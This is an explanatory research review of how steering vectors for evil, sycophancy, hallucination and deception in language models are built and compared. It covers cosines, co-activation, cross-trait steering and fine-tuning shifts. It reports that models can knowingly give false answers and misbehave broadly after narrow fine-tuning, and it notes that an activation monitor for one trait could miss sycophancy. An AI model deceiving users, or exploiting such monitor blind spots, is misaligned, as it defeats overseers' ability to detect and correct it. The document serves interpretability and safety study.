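# Correlations among steering vectors for evil, sycophancy, hallucination and deception in language models

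## How a trait becomes a direction, and four ways to compare two traits

A steering vector is a list of numbers, one for each dimension of a language model's internal state. Researchers add it to that state while the model writes to make some behaviour more or less common. They have built steering vectors for refusal, emotions and humour, and for several behaviours that developers would like to detect and suppress, including evil, sycophancy, hallucination and deception. If the vectors for evil and sycophancy largely coincide, a monitor built on one will also react to the other, and suppressing one trait will affect both. If they are separate, a model can become sycophantic without the monitor for evil detecting it.

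Trait vectors seem to be related. In *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper that reviews this research, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report from earlier work that the vectors shift together when a model undergoes further training, and that they are not perpendicular to each other. These findings come from different measurements, and neither implies the other. How researchers make the vectors helps explain why.

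### The residual stream

A transformer language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update, partly from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds it to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and it consists of one vector per token at the output of each layer. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), whose experiments use both models, reports 3,584 dimensions and 28 layers for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 4,096 dimensions and 32 layers for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A 200-token answer from the Qwen model therefore produces 5,600 vectors.

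Trait vectors rest on the idea that some directions in this space carry meaning. Beckmann and Butlin describe this geometrically. If a perpendicular is dropped from a token's activation onto a direction, the point where it lands shows how salient the corresponding feature is for that token. This picture is useful but simplified. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), an audit of 53 traits, cautions that a vector can change behaviour without being the unique or complete representation of the trait it is named after.

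### From a description to a vector

The general approach dates from 2023, when Zou, Phan and colleagues divided it in *Representation Engineering* into reading, which locates a direction for a concept, and control, which alters the activations along that direction. The 2025 survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* keeps this division. To find a direction for a behaviour such as honesty, Zou and colleagues ran the same material through a chat model under two prompts, one that called for the behaviour and one that did not. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and took the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which the differences vary most. Between 5 and 128 examples were typically enough.

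Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used a plain average instead. They wrote questions with two possible answers and made two copies of each, one ending with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and the other with the other letter. They then averaged the difference in the residual stream at that letter over many such pairs. Sycophancy and hallucination were among their seven behaviours. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the hallucination vector raised the average probability of the hallucinated answer from 0.54 to 0.78, but adding the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

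Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the procedure in *Persona Vectors* (2025) and moved it from single letters to free text. Given a plain-language description of a trait, a language model writes pairs of opposed system prompts (standing instructions given before a conversation), a set of questions, and a scoring rubric. For evil, one prompt in a pair tells the model to be malicious and the other tells it to be helpful and harmless. A typical question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. *PERSONA* (2026) applies the same automated step to personality traits and reports that the vectors work well whichever model writes the prompts, including small open ones.

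The model under study then answers every question under both kinds of prompt. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) follows trait vectors through the training of the model OLMo-3. It combines each of 20 questions with 5 phrasings of the instruction, which gives 100 prompts per trait. A second language model acts as judge and scores each response from 0 to 100, once for the intended disposition and once for coherence. The researchers keep only responses that score above 50 on both.

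The filter matters because models do not always comply. When Zeng and colleagues put the word "evil" in the system prompt of gpt-oss-20b, the model refused to write the malicious answers, so there were no positive examples to subtract from. It is also unclear how reliable the judge's scores are near the cut-off of 50. Human raters agreed with the judge of Moskvoretskii and colleagues in 91% of comparisons, but the test was easy because each comparison paired an answer the judge had scored below 20 with one it had scored above 70.

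For each surviving response the researchers record the residual stream at a chosen layer and average it over the tokens. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of steering in the writing and grading of short answers, lists three choices of tokens: all those of the prompt, the last one of the prompt, or all those of the response. The persona-vector pipeline uses the response. *SYNC* (2026), a paper on steering several personas, gives the reason: the response as a whole carries a persona, and no single token does. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the average activation at layer $\ell$ over the response $x$, and $D_t^+$ and $D_t^-$ are the responses that do and do not show trait $t$, the trait vector is the difference of the two means:

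$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x \in D_t^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x \in D_t^-} h_\ell(x)$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as the topics of the questions, but not what the positive prompts of different traits have in common. Prompts for malice and prompts for fabrication, for example, are both instructions to misbehave. If the model represents that shared feature along some direction, the direction will be part of both vectors. If each vector is the sum of this shared part and a part specific to its trait, and all three parts are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the two vectors is 0.5 even though the trait-specific parts don't overlap.

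A middling cosine between two different traits is also hard to interpret, because two vectors for the same trait can have a cosine no higher. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. All three steered the model towards evil, yet the cosines between them were below 0.5.

### Steering and projection

To steer, researchers add a multiple of the vector to the residual stream at each step of generation:

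$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, v_{t,\ell}$$

A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the trait and a negative one weaken it. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degrade the text, which limits the usable range of $\alpha$. Trait vectors also differ in length, so the same $\alpha$ can change the activations slightly for one trait and greatly for another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoid this by scaling the vector to length 1 and multiplying it by the typical length of an activation at that layer, so their coefficient gives the size of the change as a fraction of that typical length. Comparisons of the effects of two trait vectors should include a correction of this kind.

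A comparison between two traits also needs vectors from the same layer. Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors for one behaviour become less similar as the layers they come from get further apart. *Persona Matters* intervenes about halfway through the model, because earlier work had found middle layers the most effective.

Projection uses the same vector to take a reading and leaves the model undisturbed:

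$$p_t(x) = \frac{h_\ell(x)\cdot v_{t,\ell}}{\lVert v_{t,\ell}\rVert}$$

The result is the activation's component along the trait vector, and a higher value means that the trait is more active. Researchers can also measure this component at each token. Panickssery and colleagues did this for a reply from Llama 2 7B Chat to a request for help with hacking an account. They found that the component along the refusal vector was positive for phrases of refusal and negative for the phrase that described the hacking.

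Zou and colleagues argue that projecting activations onto a direction establishes only a correlation between the activations and a concept. To show that the direction causes a behaviour, one has to steer the model by pushing its activations along the direction and see whether the behaviour changes. To show that the model depends on the direction, one has to remove it, by subtracting from each activation its component along $v$, and measure what the model loses.

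### The four traits

The judge's rubric and the system prompts both derive from the verbal definition of a trait, so the definition shapes the vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues define evil as a disposition to seek to harm people, manipulate them or make them suffer, out of malice. Zeng and colleagues describe the evil model as one that pursues harmful, *deceptive* or malicious outcomes. Deception is thus part of the meaning of "evil" in this literature, so some overlap between an evil vector and a deception vector is to be expected.

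Sycophancy means agreeing with the user or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. If asked whether a friend's business idea is as brilliant as the friend believes, a sycophantic model will say yes whatever the idea is. Hallucination means stating invented content as fact. Zeng and colleagues elicit it with questions such as what the main points of Einstein's unpublished paper on telepathy are. A hallucinating model will invent these points.

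Deception is the production of a false belief in the user by stating or implying something that the model itself represents as false. The last condition separates lying from hallucinating. Zou and colleagues draw the line through a pair of terms: a truthful model avoids false statements, while an honest one asserts what it thinks is true. A model can fail to be truthful because it has the facts wrong, which is a failure of capability, or because its output departs from what it represents, which is dishonesty. In one of their examples the model plays a student with a D- who has got rid of the teacher's gradebook. Asked what it would report if it could not afford a bad grade, the model answers B+ and adds that this is a lie. Nobody could mistake that for a hallucination. (Usage is not uniform, though. In their review of earlier work the same authors list hallucination as an unintentional form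 of deception.)

Most cases are harder to judge, because a false sentence looks the same whatever caused it. Zou and colleagues tried to address this by examining the model's activations as well as its answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, LLaMA-2-Chat 70B had an accuracy of 29.9% under the standard scoring. A truthfulness direction read from the same model's activations picked the right answer up to 69.8% of the time. They conclude that the model knowingly gives answers at odds with its internal concept of truth. The gap shows that the activations hold information about the correct answer that the output does not reflect. Calling this dishonesty requires further evidence, because the model may not use that direction when it answers, and by their own standard a reading is only correlational.

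The hallucination vector has the same problem. Its positive examples come from a model instructed to make things up, and that model may well represent the content internally as made up. The judge reads only the text, so it cannot tell whether this is happening. The hallucination vector could therefore partly represent fabrication on request, which is closer to lying than the spontaneous errors that trouble users are.

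### Four comparisons

Given a vector for each of two traits, $a$ and $b$, researchers can compare the vectors' directions, the projections of activations onto them, the effects of steering with them, or the changes training causes.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposed. It needs no text beyond what was used to extract the vectors. The size of a cosine can be judged against what chance would produce. If one direction is fixed and the other is a random vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, the cosine is the random vector's coordinate along the fixed direction. The squares of the random vector's $d$ coordinates sum to 1, so each square averages $1/d$, and the typical size of the cosine is $1/\sqrt{d}$. That is about 0.017 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct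 and 0.016 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a cosine of 0.1 is about six times what chance would give.

This standard is too low, however, because it assumes that a random vector is equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more along some directions than others. If activations are centred on zero with variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ along their principal axes, two vectors drawn independently from that distribution have a typical cosine of about $\sqrt{\sum\lambda_i^2}\,/\sum\lambda_i$, which equals $1/\sqrt{d}$ when the variances are equal. If all the variance were spread evenly over just 20 directions, the typical cosine would be 0.22, and a cosine of 0.2 between two traits would be unremarkable.

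Co-activation is the correlation between two traits' readings across a set of responses, where each reading is the projection of a response's activations onto a trait vector. Perpendicular vectors can still give correlated readings. Suppose activations have two dimensions, which vary independently across responses with variance 9 on the first axis and 1 on the second. Let the trait vectors be $a = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, which are perpendicular and so have cosine 0. Each projection has variance $(9+1)/2 = 5$, the covariance between them is $(9-1)/2 = 4$, and the correlation is $4/5 = 0.8$. The correlation is high because both vectors have the same positive component along the first axis, where most of the variation occurs. If that axis represented, for example, how far a response departs from the model's usual polite manner, the two traits would appear to rise and fall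 together for that reason alone.

In general, let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations, the table that records how each pair of coordinates varies together across the responses. Then

$$\operatorname{corr}(p_a, p_b) = \frac{a^{\top}\Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{(a^{\top}\Sigma\, a)(b^{\top}\Sigma\, b)}}$$

This correlation equals the cosine when the activations vary equally and independently in all directions, but for other $\Sigma$ it can be higher or lower. With the same variances of 9 and 1, the vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-9)$ have a cosine of −0.62, but their projections are uncorrelated. Co-activation also depends on the choice of responses. On a different set of prompts, where the variances were 1 and 9, the correlation of 0.8 would become −0.8 even though neither vector changed.

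Cross-trait steering measures behaviour: add the vector for $a$ while the model writes, and have the judge score the output for $b$. In an early example, Panickssery and colleagues subtracted their sycophancy vector, and the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA improved slightly. Cosine and co-activation are symmetric, but the effects of steering need not be. For example, the evil vector might make a model sycophantic even if the sycophancy vector never makes it evil. Steering with $a$ can also affect $b$ when the cosine is 0. At the layer of intervention, adding $\alpha v_a$ changes the projection on $b$ by $\alpha\lVert v_a\rVert$ times the cosine, which is zero for perpendicular vectors. But later layers transform the altered activation non-linearly, and each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so $b$ can still change.

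Joint change after fine-tuning describes how two traits change together when developers train a finished model further on new examples. Researchers run the same prompts through the model before and after, subtract the mean activations, and project this fine-tuning shift onto both trait vectors. They can also have the judge score both traits before and after. Much of the interest in this comparison comes from emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. For example, a model trained to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files may then name Hitler as its ideal dinner guest.

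Beckmann and Butlin point out that a simple fine-tuning method can learn to add one constant vector to the residual stream, which is the same as steering if that vector lies along a trait direction. In that case, the cosine between the two trait directions does determine how far the second projection moves with the first at that layer. But the shift need not lie along either trait direction. In the two-dimensional example, a fine-tune that moved the mean activation one unit along the first axis would raise both projections by about 0.71, although the vectors are perpendicular. Two traits can therefore rise together after training without sharing a direction, because training can shift activations along a third direction that partly aligns with both.

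## Thirteen trait vectors compared directly

The most direct way to measure how much evil, deception and sycophancy overlap is to make all three vectors by the same procedure and compute the cosines between them. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) did this for 13 traits in *ORBIT*. They wanted to steer a model towards several traits at once, which is harder when the vectors overlap or oppose each other. They computed the cosines to check TraitFactory, the dataset they built for that work.

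### The dataset and its cosines

TraitFactory has 1,077 questions in 22 categories, including ethical dilemmas, career decisions, relationship advice and technical explanations. GPT-4o-Mini, a small OpenAI model, was instructed to write questions whose answers would show the respondent's personality. The questions do not mention any trait, so the same set is used for all 13 traits, which include evil, deception, dishonesty, honesty, sycophancy, empathy and humour.

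Each trait has five positive and five negative system prompts. For deception, one positive prompt tells the model to give answers that mislead, omit key facts or are false, and its negative counterpart tells the model to be completely honest and transparent. Ghasemi and colleagues used several phrasings, following the persona-vector work, so that a vector would depend less on the wording of any one prompt.

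That work reads the activations over the response, but they read them at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. A refusal therefore cannot spoil the positive examples. However, the vector captures the state of a model that has just been told to deceive, whether or not it would comply.

Most of the cosines between the 13 vectors are small. Ghasemi and colleagues quote two exceptions, 0.76 for deception with dishonesty and about −0.52 for honesty with dishonesty. They show the other pairs only as colours in a heatmap, so they give no figures for evil with deception, evil with sycophancy or deception with sycophancy. They don't name the model used for the heatmap. They say the few large entries belong to traits with related meanings, but the definitions of evil and deception overlap, so readers can't infer from this whether that pair's cosine is large.

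*Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) compares a sycophancy vector with vectors for the six traits of HEXACO, a model of human personality, in Llama and Qwen models of 3 billion parameters or fewer. Sycophancy aligned most with extraversion. It also had a notable correlation with Honesty-Humility, which the paper attributes to the modesty in that trait. These results are preliminary, and Honesty-Humility is too broad to treat as the opposite of deception.

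The two quoted cosines still help in interpreting the rest. Deception and dishonesty are near-synonyms, yet their vectors have a cosine of only 0.76, so 0.4 or 0.5 between two different traits would be substantial. Honesty and dishonesty are opposites, so one might expect their vectors to have a cosine near −1. It would be exactly −1 if the honesty vector used the dishonesty prompts with positive and negative swapped.

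One possible explanation for the gap is that the two vectors share a component. Suppose that the honesty vector is $s + h$ and the dishonesty vector is $s - h$, where $s$ and $h$ are perpendicular. The cosine is then

$$\frac{\lVert s\rVert^2 - \lVert h\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2 + \lVert h\rVert^2}$$

which equals −0.52 when $s$ is 0.56 times as long as $h$. The shared part might be a preoccupation with whether statements are true, which a model playing either character could have. The other explanation is that one or both vectors are imprecise.

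### What an average over layers can hide

Each of these cosines is an average over every point where the model normalises the residual stream. Ghasemi and colleagues compute separate vectors at each point and take the cosine there. The points come twice per layer, before the attention step and before the feed-forward step, so Qwen2.5-7B, one of their three models, has 56.

If two trait vectors had a cosine of 0.6 in a quarter of the layers and 0 in the rest, their average across layers would be 0.15, and the traits would look nearly unrelated. If the cosine were 0.4 in the first half of the model and −0.4 in the second, the average would be 0. For steering at a single layer, the relevant cosine is the one at that layer.

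Ghasemi and colleagues also made vectors for five conversational tones, and the cosines between these did change with depth. The same pair of tones could go from nearly perpendicular at one layer to strongly opposed at another. At layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B, the cosine was −0.45 between concise and expert and 0.46 between casual and empathetic. They don't report the cosines between the 13 traits layer by layer, but the lengths of the trait vectors also vary with depth. In the same model, the longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times as long at layer 14, and which trait had the longest vector changed with depth.

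The average also gives too much weight to the earliest points. At the first point, before any attention, the last token carries no information from the system prompt, so its activation is the same under the positive and negative prompts. At the next few points, the two activations probably differ little, so the cosines there may be due more to noise than to the traits.

### What happens when the vectors are added

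Ghasemi and colleagues used five of the traits in their steering experiments: evil, deception, sycophancy, empathy and humour. They tested each trait alone, all 10 pairs and all 10 triples. The simplest method added the vectors of all the chosen traits to the activations at once. For each combination, they searched for the greatest steering strength that left the text coherent. GPT-4o-Mini then scored every response from 0 to 10 on each target trait.

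They summarise the result in a measure called geometric gain. If $\Delta_k$ is the change in the score for trait $k$ relative to the unsteered model, and there are $K$ target traits, then

$$\text{gain} = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\prod_k \Delta_k\Big)\cdot\exp\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ln|\Delta_k|\Big)$$

The gain is the signed geometric mean of the changes. If one trait rises by 4 points and another by 1, the gain is 2. If the second rises by only 0.01, the gain is 0.2, although the ordinary average is still about 2. The gain is therefore high only when all the target traits change. The table below gives the gain from adding the vectors and from the paper's own method, which rotates the activations.

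| Model | Method | One trait | Two traits | Three traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Addition | +2.84 | +0.23 | +0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rotation | +3.13 | +1.29 | +0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Addition | +2.30 | +0.49 | +0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rotation | +4.36 | +2.32 | +0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Addition | +1.83 | +0.99 | +0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rotation | +2.52 | +1.67 | +1.22 |

On Qwen, combining vectors by addition nearly stops working once a second trait is added. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gain falls by about half and then stays level. Anyone claiming that trait vectors generally interfere with each other when added would have to explain this difference between models.

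Ghasemi and colleagues state that a positive gain requires every trait to improve, but their formula also gives a positive gain when two traits both get worse, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. With a single trait, the gain should equal the change in score. Yet the average score on Qwen rose from 1.29 to 2.89, a change of 1.60 points, while the reported gain is 2.84. They do not explain the discrepancy. The plain averages still support the main finding. The score went from 1.66 to 1.69 with two traits and from 1.79 to 1.84 with three.

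The *unsteered* scores in these comparisons also rise, from 1.29 to 1.66 to 1.79. These averages should be about equal, because each of the five traits appears in the same number of pairs and the same number of triples. The judge scores all the target traits of a combination in one call, so its score for one trait may depend on which others it scores with it. The rise from 1.29 to 1.66 is larger than the gain of 0.23 for two traits.

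We would learn little about evil, deception and sycophancy from even a reliable figure. Only 1 of the 10 triples consists of all three traits, and 3 of the 10 pairs join two of them. The other seven pairs include empathy or humour. If the first three pairs each had a gain of 2 and the other seven each had about −0.53, the average would still be 0.23.

A low gain for a particular pair would not show that its vectors overlap either. Overlapping vectors should be easier to combine, since adding either one raises both traits. A low gain can come from opposing vectors, which cancel, or from perpendicular vectors, which share a limited dose. The sum of $K$ perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length $\sqrt{K}$, so if the text stays coherent only up to some total length, each trait gets 71% of its single-trait dose in a pair and 58% in a triple. A high gain is just as ambiguous, because it could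 come from two independent traits or from two nearly identical vectors.

The rotation method builds a subspace that contains the directions of all the target traits, then turns the part of each activation that lies in this subspace towards a combined target without changing its length. It uses essentially the same trait directions as addition, so the relations between traits are much the same. Yet on Qwen its gain for two traits is 1.29, compared with 0.23 for addition, and the average share of target traits that improve is 61%, compared with 29%. This again implies that much of the failure of addition comes from how it applies the vectors. Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that added vectors accumulate from layer to layer and degrade the text, so researchers can intervene at only a few layers, while a rotation can be applied at every layer.

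Removing the overlap between trait vectors did not help in two studies, which suggests that overlap is not the main obstacle. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that making all the vectors for human personality traits perpendicular substantially weakened the steering. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* also made correlated trait vectors perpendicular, and found a negligible change in behaviour.

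### How well one trait's direction is known

The cosine between two traits is meaningful only if each trait has a definite direction. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption indirectly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by computing the directions for deception and sycophancy in five ways each.

Two of the five directions are differences of means, like the trait vectors described so far. The other three come from logistic regression, which fits a boundary between the positive and negative examples and takes the direction perpendicular to it. Each method has one version that uses the last token and one that averages over all the tokens under study. The fifth direction comes from a logistic regression that learns how much weight to give each token.

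The two estimators can disagree even with unlimited data, because logistic regression gives less weight to axes along which the examples vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the trait. Suppose the two class means differ by $(1,1)$ and the examples in each class are normally distributed, with variance 9 on the first axis and 1 on the second. The difference of means points along $(1,1)$. Unpenalized logistic regression would divide each coordinate by its variance and point along $(1/9, 1)$. The two vectors for the same trait, estimated from the same data, would then have a cosine of 0.78.

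For deception, Bajwa and Poesio used 306 facts. The system prompt tells the model that it is either honest or deceptive, and the reply is one of these facts with its last five words removed, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The reply is the same under both prompts, so the direction has to come from how the model processes it under each instruction. For sycophancy, a professor states a belief, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and the reply either agrees or corrects the professor. In about 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, the professor is right and the reply agrees, so that agreement alone does not count as sycophancy.

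They then measured how often each direction scores a random example of the behaviour higher than a random counterexample, where 0.5 is chance. On a small set of deception scenarios built like the training data, with the same answer given under two framings, four of the directions scored between 0.96 and 0.99 and the fifth scored 0.82. On role-played lies, where the honest and deceptive answers use different words, all five scored between 0.55 and 0.71. On sycophancy about arithmetic, which none of the training examples covered, they scored between 0.80 and 0.88.

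Directions with similar detection scores can still differ, and the three that Bajwa and Poesio used for steering had different effects. They applied each direction to the text of an honest exchange and asked the model whether the assistant in it was being deceptive. On the small set of scenarios, the difference of means averaged over tokens made the model slightly more inclined to answer yes as the strength increased, while the corresponding logistic regression made it slightly less inclined. Their detection scores were 0.99 and 0.97, respectively. For sycophancy, only the logistic regression with learned token weights steadily moved the model's answers the expected way. The difference of means moved them the wrong way at one of the positive strengths, and ordinary logistic regression had almost no effect.

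Part of the problem with sycophancy is that the sycophantic and candid example replies differ mainly in their final word, so averaging over the whole reply dilutes the difference. This may be less of a problem for trait vectors from longer, free-form answers.

Bajwa and Poesio also computed the cosines between the five directions for each behaviour, but they show them only in a heatmap. They do not compare deception with sycophancy, and the deception directions come from layer 12 while the sycophancy directions come from layer 19.

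### Correcting a cosine for imprecise vectors

Agreement between estimators is different from reliability, which is the agreement between two vectors made by the *same* method from fresh questions and prompts. Ghasemi and colleagues come close to testing reliability, but they keep each trait vector fixed. They vary the number of contrastive pairs, from 10 to 150, only for a second axis that their method uses alongside the trait vector, and they find little change in steering.

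Reliability matters because it limits how large a cosine between two traits can be. Suppose that a measured vector is the sum of the trait's true vector $t$ and an error $e$. In a space of thousands of dimensions, errors that arise independently will usually be close to perpendicular to each other and to the true vectors. Two independent measurements of trait $a$ then have a cosine of about

$$r_a = \frac{\lVert t_a\rVert^2}{\lVert t_a\rVert^2 + \lVert e_a\rVert^2}$$

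which is the reliability. The errors lengthen both vectors without adding to their overlap, so the measured cosine between traits $a$ and $b$ is smaller than the true one:

$$\cos(v_a, v_b) \approx \cos(t_a, t_b)\,\sqrt{r_a r_b}$$

Psychologists use the same correction for correlations between test scores. In an invented example, the vectors for evil and deception have a measured cosine of 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8. The square root of 0.7 × 0.8 is about 0.75, so the corrected cosine is 0.4 / 0.75, or about 0.53. With these reliabilities, the measured cosine would be only about 0.75 even if the two traits had the same true direction.

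The correction makes a very small cosine large only if the vectors are unreliable. With the same reliabilities, it raises a cosine of 0.1 to 0.13. A true cosine of 0.4 would appear as 0.1 only if both reliabilities were about 0.25.

The formula also helps explain why the measured cosine between honesty and dishonesty is only −0.52, if we treat the averaged cosines as though they came from a single layer. Because a true cosine cannot exceed 1, the measured 0.76 between deception and dishonesty implies that the product of their reliabilities is at least 0.76², or 0.58. The reliability of the dishonesty vector must therefore also be at least 0.58. If honesty were the exact opposite of dishonesty and measurement error alone explained why their cosine is −0.52 rather than −1, the product of their reliabilities would be 0.52², or 0.27, and the honesty vector's reliability could be no higher than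 0.47. That is possible, but the two vectors come from the same questions and the same number of prompts, so there is no obvious reason why honesty should be so much harder to measure. It seems more likely that the model does not represent honesty simply as the reverse of dishonesty.

All of this assumes that the errors in the two vectors are independent, but in TraitFactory they may not be. The traits share a set of questions, and their positive prompts may share phrases that the negative prompts lack. An error common to both vectors raises the measured cosine, and dividing by the square root raises it further. Repeating the measurement with similar prompts would not expose the problem, because the same error would recur and make the reliability look high.

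## Large maps of traits and the number of dimensions they fill

A cosine of 0.4 between the vectors for evil and deception would mean little if two randomly chosen traits typically had a cosine that large. Two studies allow this comparison by extracting vectors for hundreds of traits and analysing them together. Both use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary next most, and so on. If a handful of these components account for most of the variation, many traits must overlap, whether or not they are vices. If the first component runs from good traits to bad ones, that would be a simple explanation for any resemblance between the vectors for different vices.

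### 240 traits and the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped 240 traits in three models, using the persona-vector method to make a vector for each trait. The table lists the five traits closest to each end of the first component.

| Model | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | methodical, calm, conscientious, moderate, structuralist | edgy, whimsical, mercurial, zealous, goofy |
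| Qwen 3 32B | calm, solemn, serious, methodical, conscientious | mercurial, edgy, temperamental, irreverent, manic |
| Llama 3.3 70B | diplomatic, supportive, conscientious, strategic, earnest | flippant, impulsive, visceral, petty, bitter |

Lu and colleagues interpret this component as a measure of how well a trait fits the Assistant, the helpful character that developers train a chat model to play. This differs from moral goodness, since being whimsical or goofy does no harm and being solemn is not much of a virtue. The component comes closest to a moral axis in Llama, where they describe it as running from agreeable to antagonistic. In Qwen, the third component shows the contrast between kindness and callousness most clearly. Benevolent, forgiving and empathetic are at one end, and cynical and callous are at the other, along with esoteric and erudite.

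A separate experiment in the same paper supports this reading. Lu and colleagues computed an "Assistant Axis" by subtracting a model's average activation when playing various characters from its average activation as the default Assistant. They then asked the model to play one of 275 roles, asked it an unrelated question, and followed with a harmful request. The further the first reply lay from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often the model answered the request harmfully, but the correlation was only 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. The "angel" and "demon" roles lay at a similar distance from the Assistant, yet the model gave harmful answers more often as the demon.

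Replies near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Steering towards that end also reduced harmful answers when the model was prompted to play a dangerous character. The axis is therefore useful for detecting that the model has left its default character, but it does not distinguish well between the characters the model may have adopted.

In all of the models, evil, sycophancy, hallucination and deception are missing from the five most extreme traits at each end of the first three components. A sycophantic model is likely to be supportive and diplomatic, which would put it near the Assistant end in Llama, while a malicious one would probably be closer to the other end. If so, a monitor that detects only departures from the Assistant could miss sycophancy.

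### 385 scales and two kinds of bad

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, took their traits from an online quiz that has collected more than 77 million volunteer ratings of fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. For each of 385 scales, they had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct respond to everyday scenarios as characters from both ends of the scale, then subtracted the average layer-20 activation for one end from the average for the other.

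The prompts named a character for the model to play because it often did not act out a bad trait when given only the trait word. Of 54 scales with a morally harmful end, 18 yielded too few usable responses for that end when the prompt gave only the trait. When the prompt also named a character known for the trait, all 54 yielded enough. Maps built from trait descriptions alone may therefore miss some of the worst traits, which matter most here.

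The first component accounts for 37% of the variance, the second for 22% and the third for less than 10%. Geng and colleagues call the first an axis of intellectual competence, and the scales close to it include knowledgeable–ignorant, diligent–lazy, vague–precise and factual–exaggerating. The second is an axis of warmth and emotional tone, with scales such as warm–cold, joyful–miserable, forgiving–vengeful and cruel–kind. Geng and colleagues match the two components to two axes that psychologists found in 1968 in people's judgments of trait words, one from socially good to socially bad and the other from intellectually good to intellectually bad.

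This map has two perpendicular good-versus-bad axes. The scale nearest in meaning to evil is cruel–kind, which lies close to the warmth axis. The nearest to hallucination is probably factual–exaggerating, which lies close to the competence axis. If the vectors for evil and hallucination behaved like these two scales, they would have little in common. But the scales are rough substitutes, because exaggerating is different from inventing a source, and a scale close to one axis can still have a sizeable component along the other. Deception is harder to place, since a skilled liar may be both warm and precise.

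The first component may also reflect style as much as character. One of the scales closest to it is small-vocabulary–big-vocabulary. Vectors averaged over whole responses capture writing style, and a careful expert writes differently from someone who exaggerates. The first component in Lu and colleagues' map could also partly reflect style, because methodical and irreverent characters write differently too.

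### How people's judgments enter the map

Geng and colleagues compared the model's map with one made from the quiz. For each pair of scales, they computed how strongly the human ratings correlate across characters and how similar the model's two vectors are. Over all 73,920 pairs, the two measures correlate at 0.765. The correlation falls only to 0.708 when they leave out pairs within groups of near-synonyms.

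Some overlaps between vices may therefore come from associations in the training text. If stories tend to make cruel characters dishonest as well, a model trained on those stories could learn similar directions for cruelty and dishonesty, even if no single mechanism produces both behaviours.

The agreement with human ratings comes partly from the method, though. Geng and colleagues used human ratings to choose the characters for each end of a scale. The 385 scales have five characters at each end, or 3,850 places in total, but use only 877 different characters, so each appears more than four times on average. If readers consider the same villains both cruel and vengeful, the vectors for those two scales will partly come from the model playing the same people. On 220 scales where both methods worked, prompts with only the trait word gave a correlation of 0.635 with the human map, compared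 with 0.775 for prompts that also named a character. Most of the agreement therefore remains without the characters, at least on scales where the model did not refuse to play either end.

The study also has some of the reliability data that Ghasemi and colleagues' cosines lack. Geng and colleagues made up to five vectors for each scale, each from a different pair of characters, and found a median similarity of 0.595 between vectors for the same scale. If their errors are independent, the average of $n$ vectors that each have reliability $r$ has reliability

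$$r_n = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With $n = 5$ and $r = 0.595$, this gives about 0.88. The five vectors share the same scenarios, so the figure for new scenarios is probably lower. Still, correcting for the error implied by 0.88 would raise a cosine of 0.40 only to about 0.45.

### Big Five vectors and sycophancy

Psychologists often describe personality with five broad dimensions, the Big Five. *PERSONA* has vectors for both poles of each dimension, such as outgoing and solitary for extraversion, and describes the vectors as approximately perpendicular. However, opposite poles have strongly negative cosines, and some vectors from different dimensions also overlap. For example, "nervous" and "careless" have a positive cosine, which the paper attributes to texts that associate anxiety with poor attention or clumsiness.

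The paper also tests independence by steering. The researchers held the outgoing vector at a fixed strength and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to +2. At layer 20, the agreeableness score rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while the extraversion score rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. This is good evidence that compassion can change without much change in extraversion. However, the test covers only one pair of dimensions, and a pair whose vectors are known to overlap, such as nervous and careless, would have been more informative.

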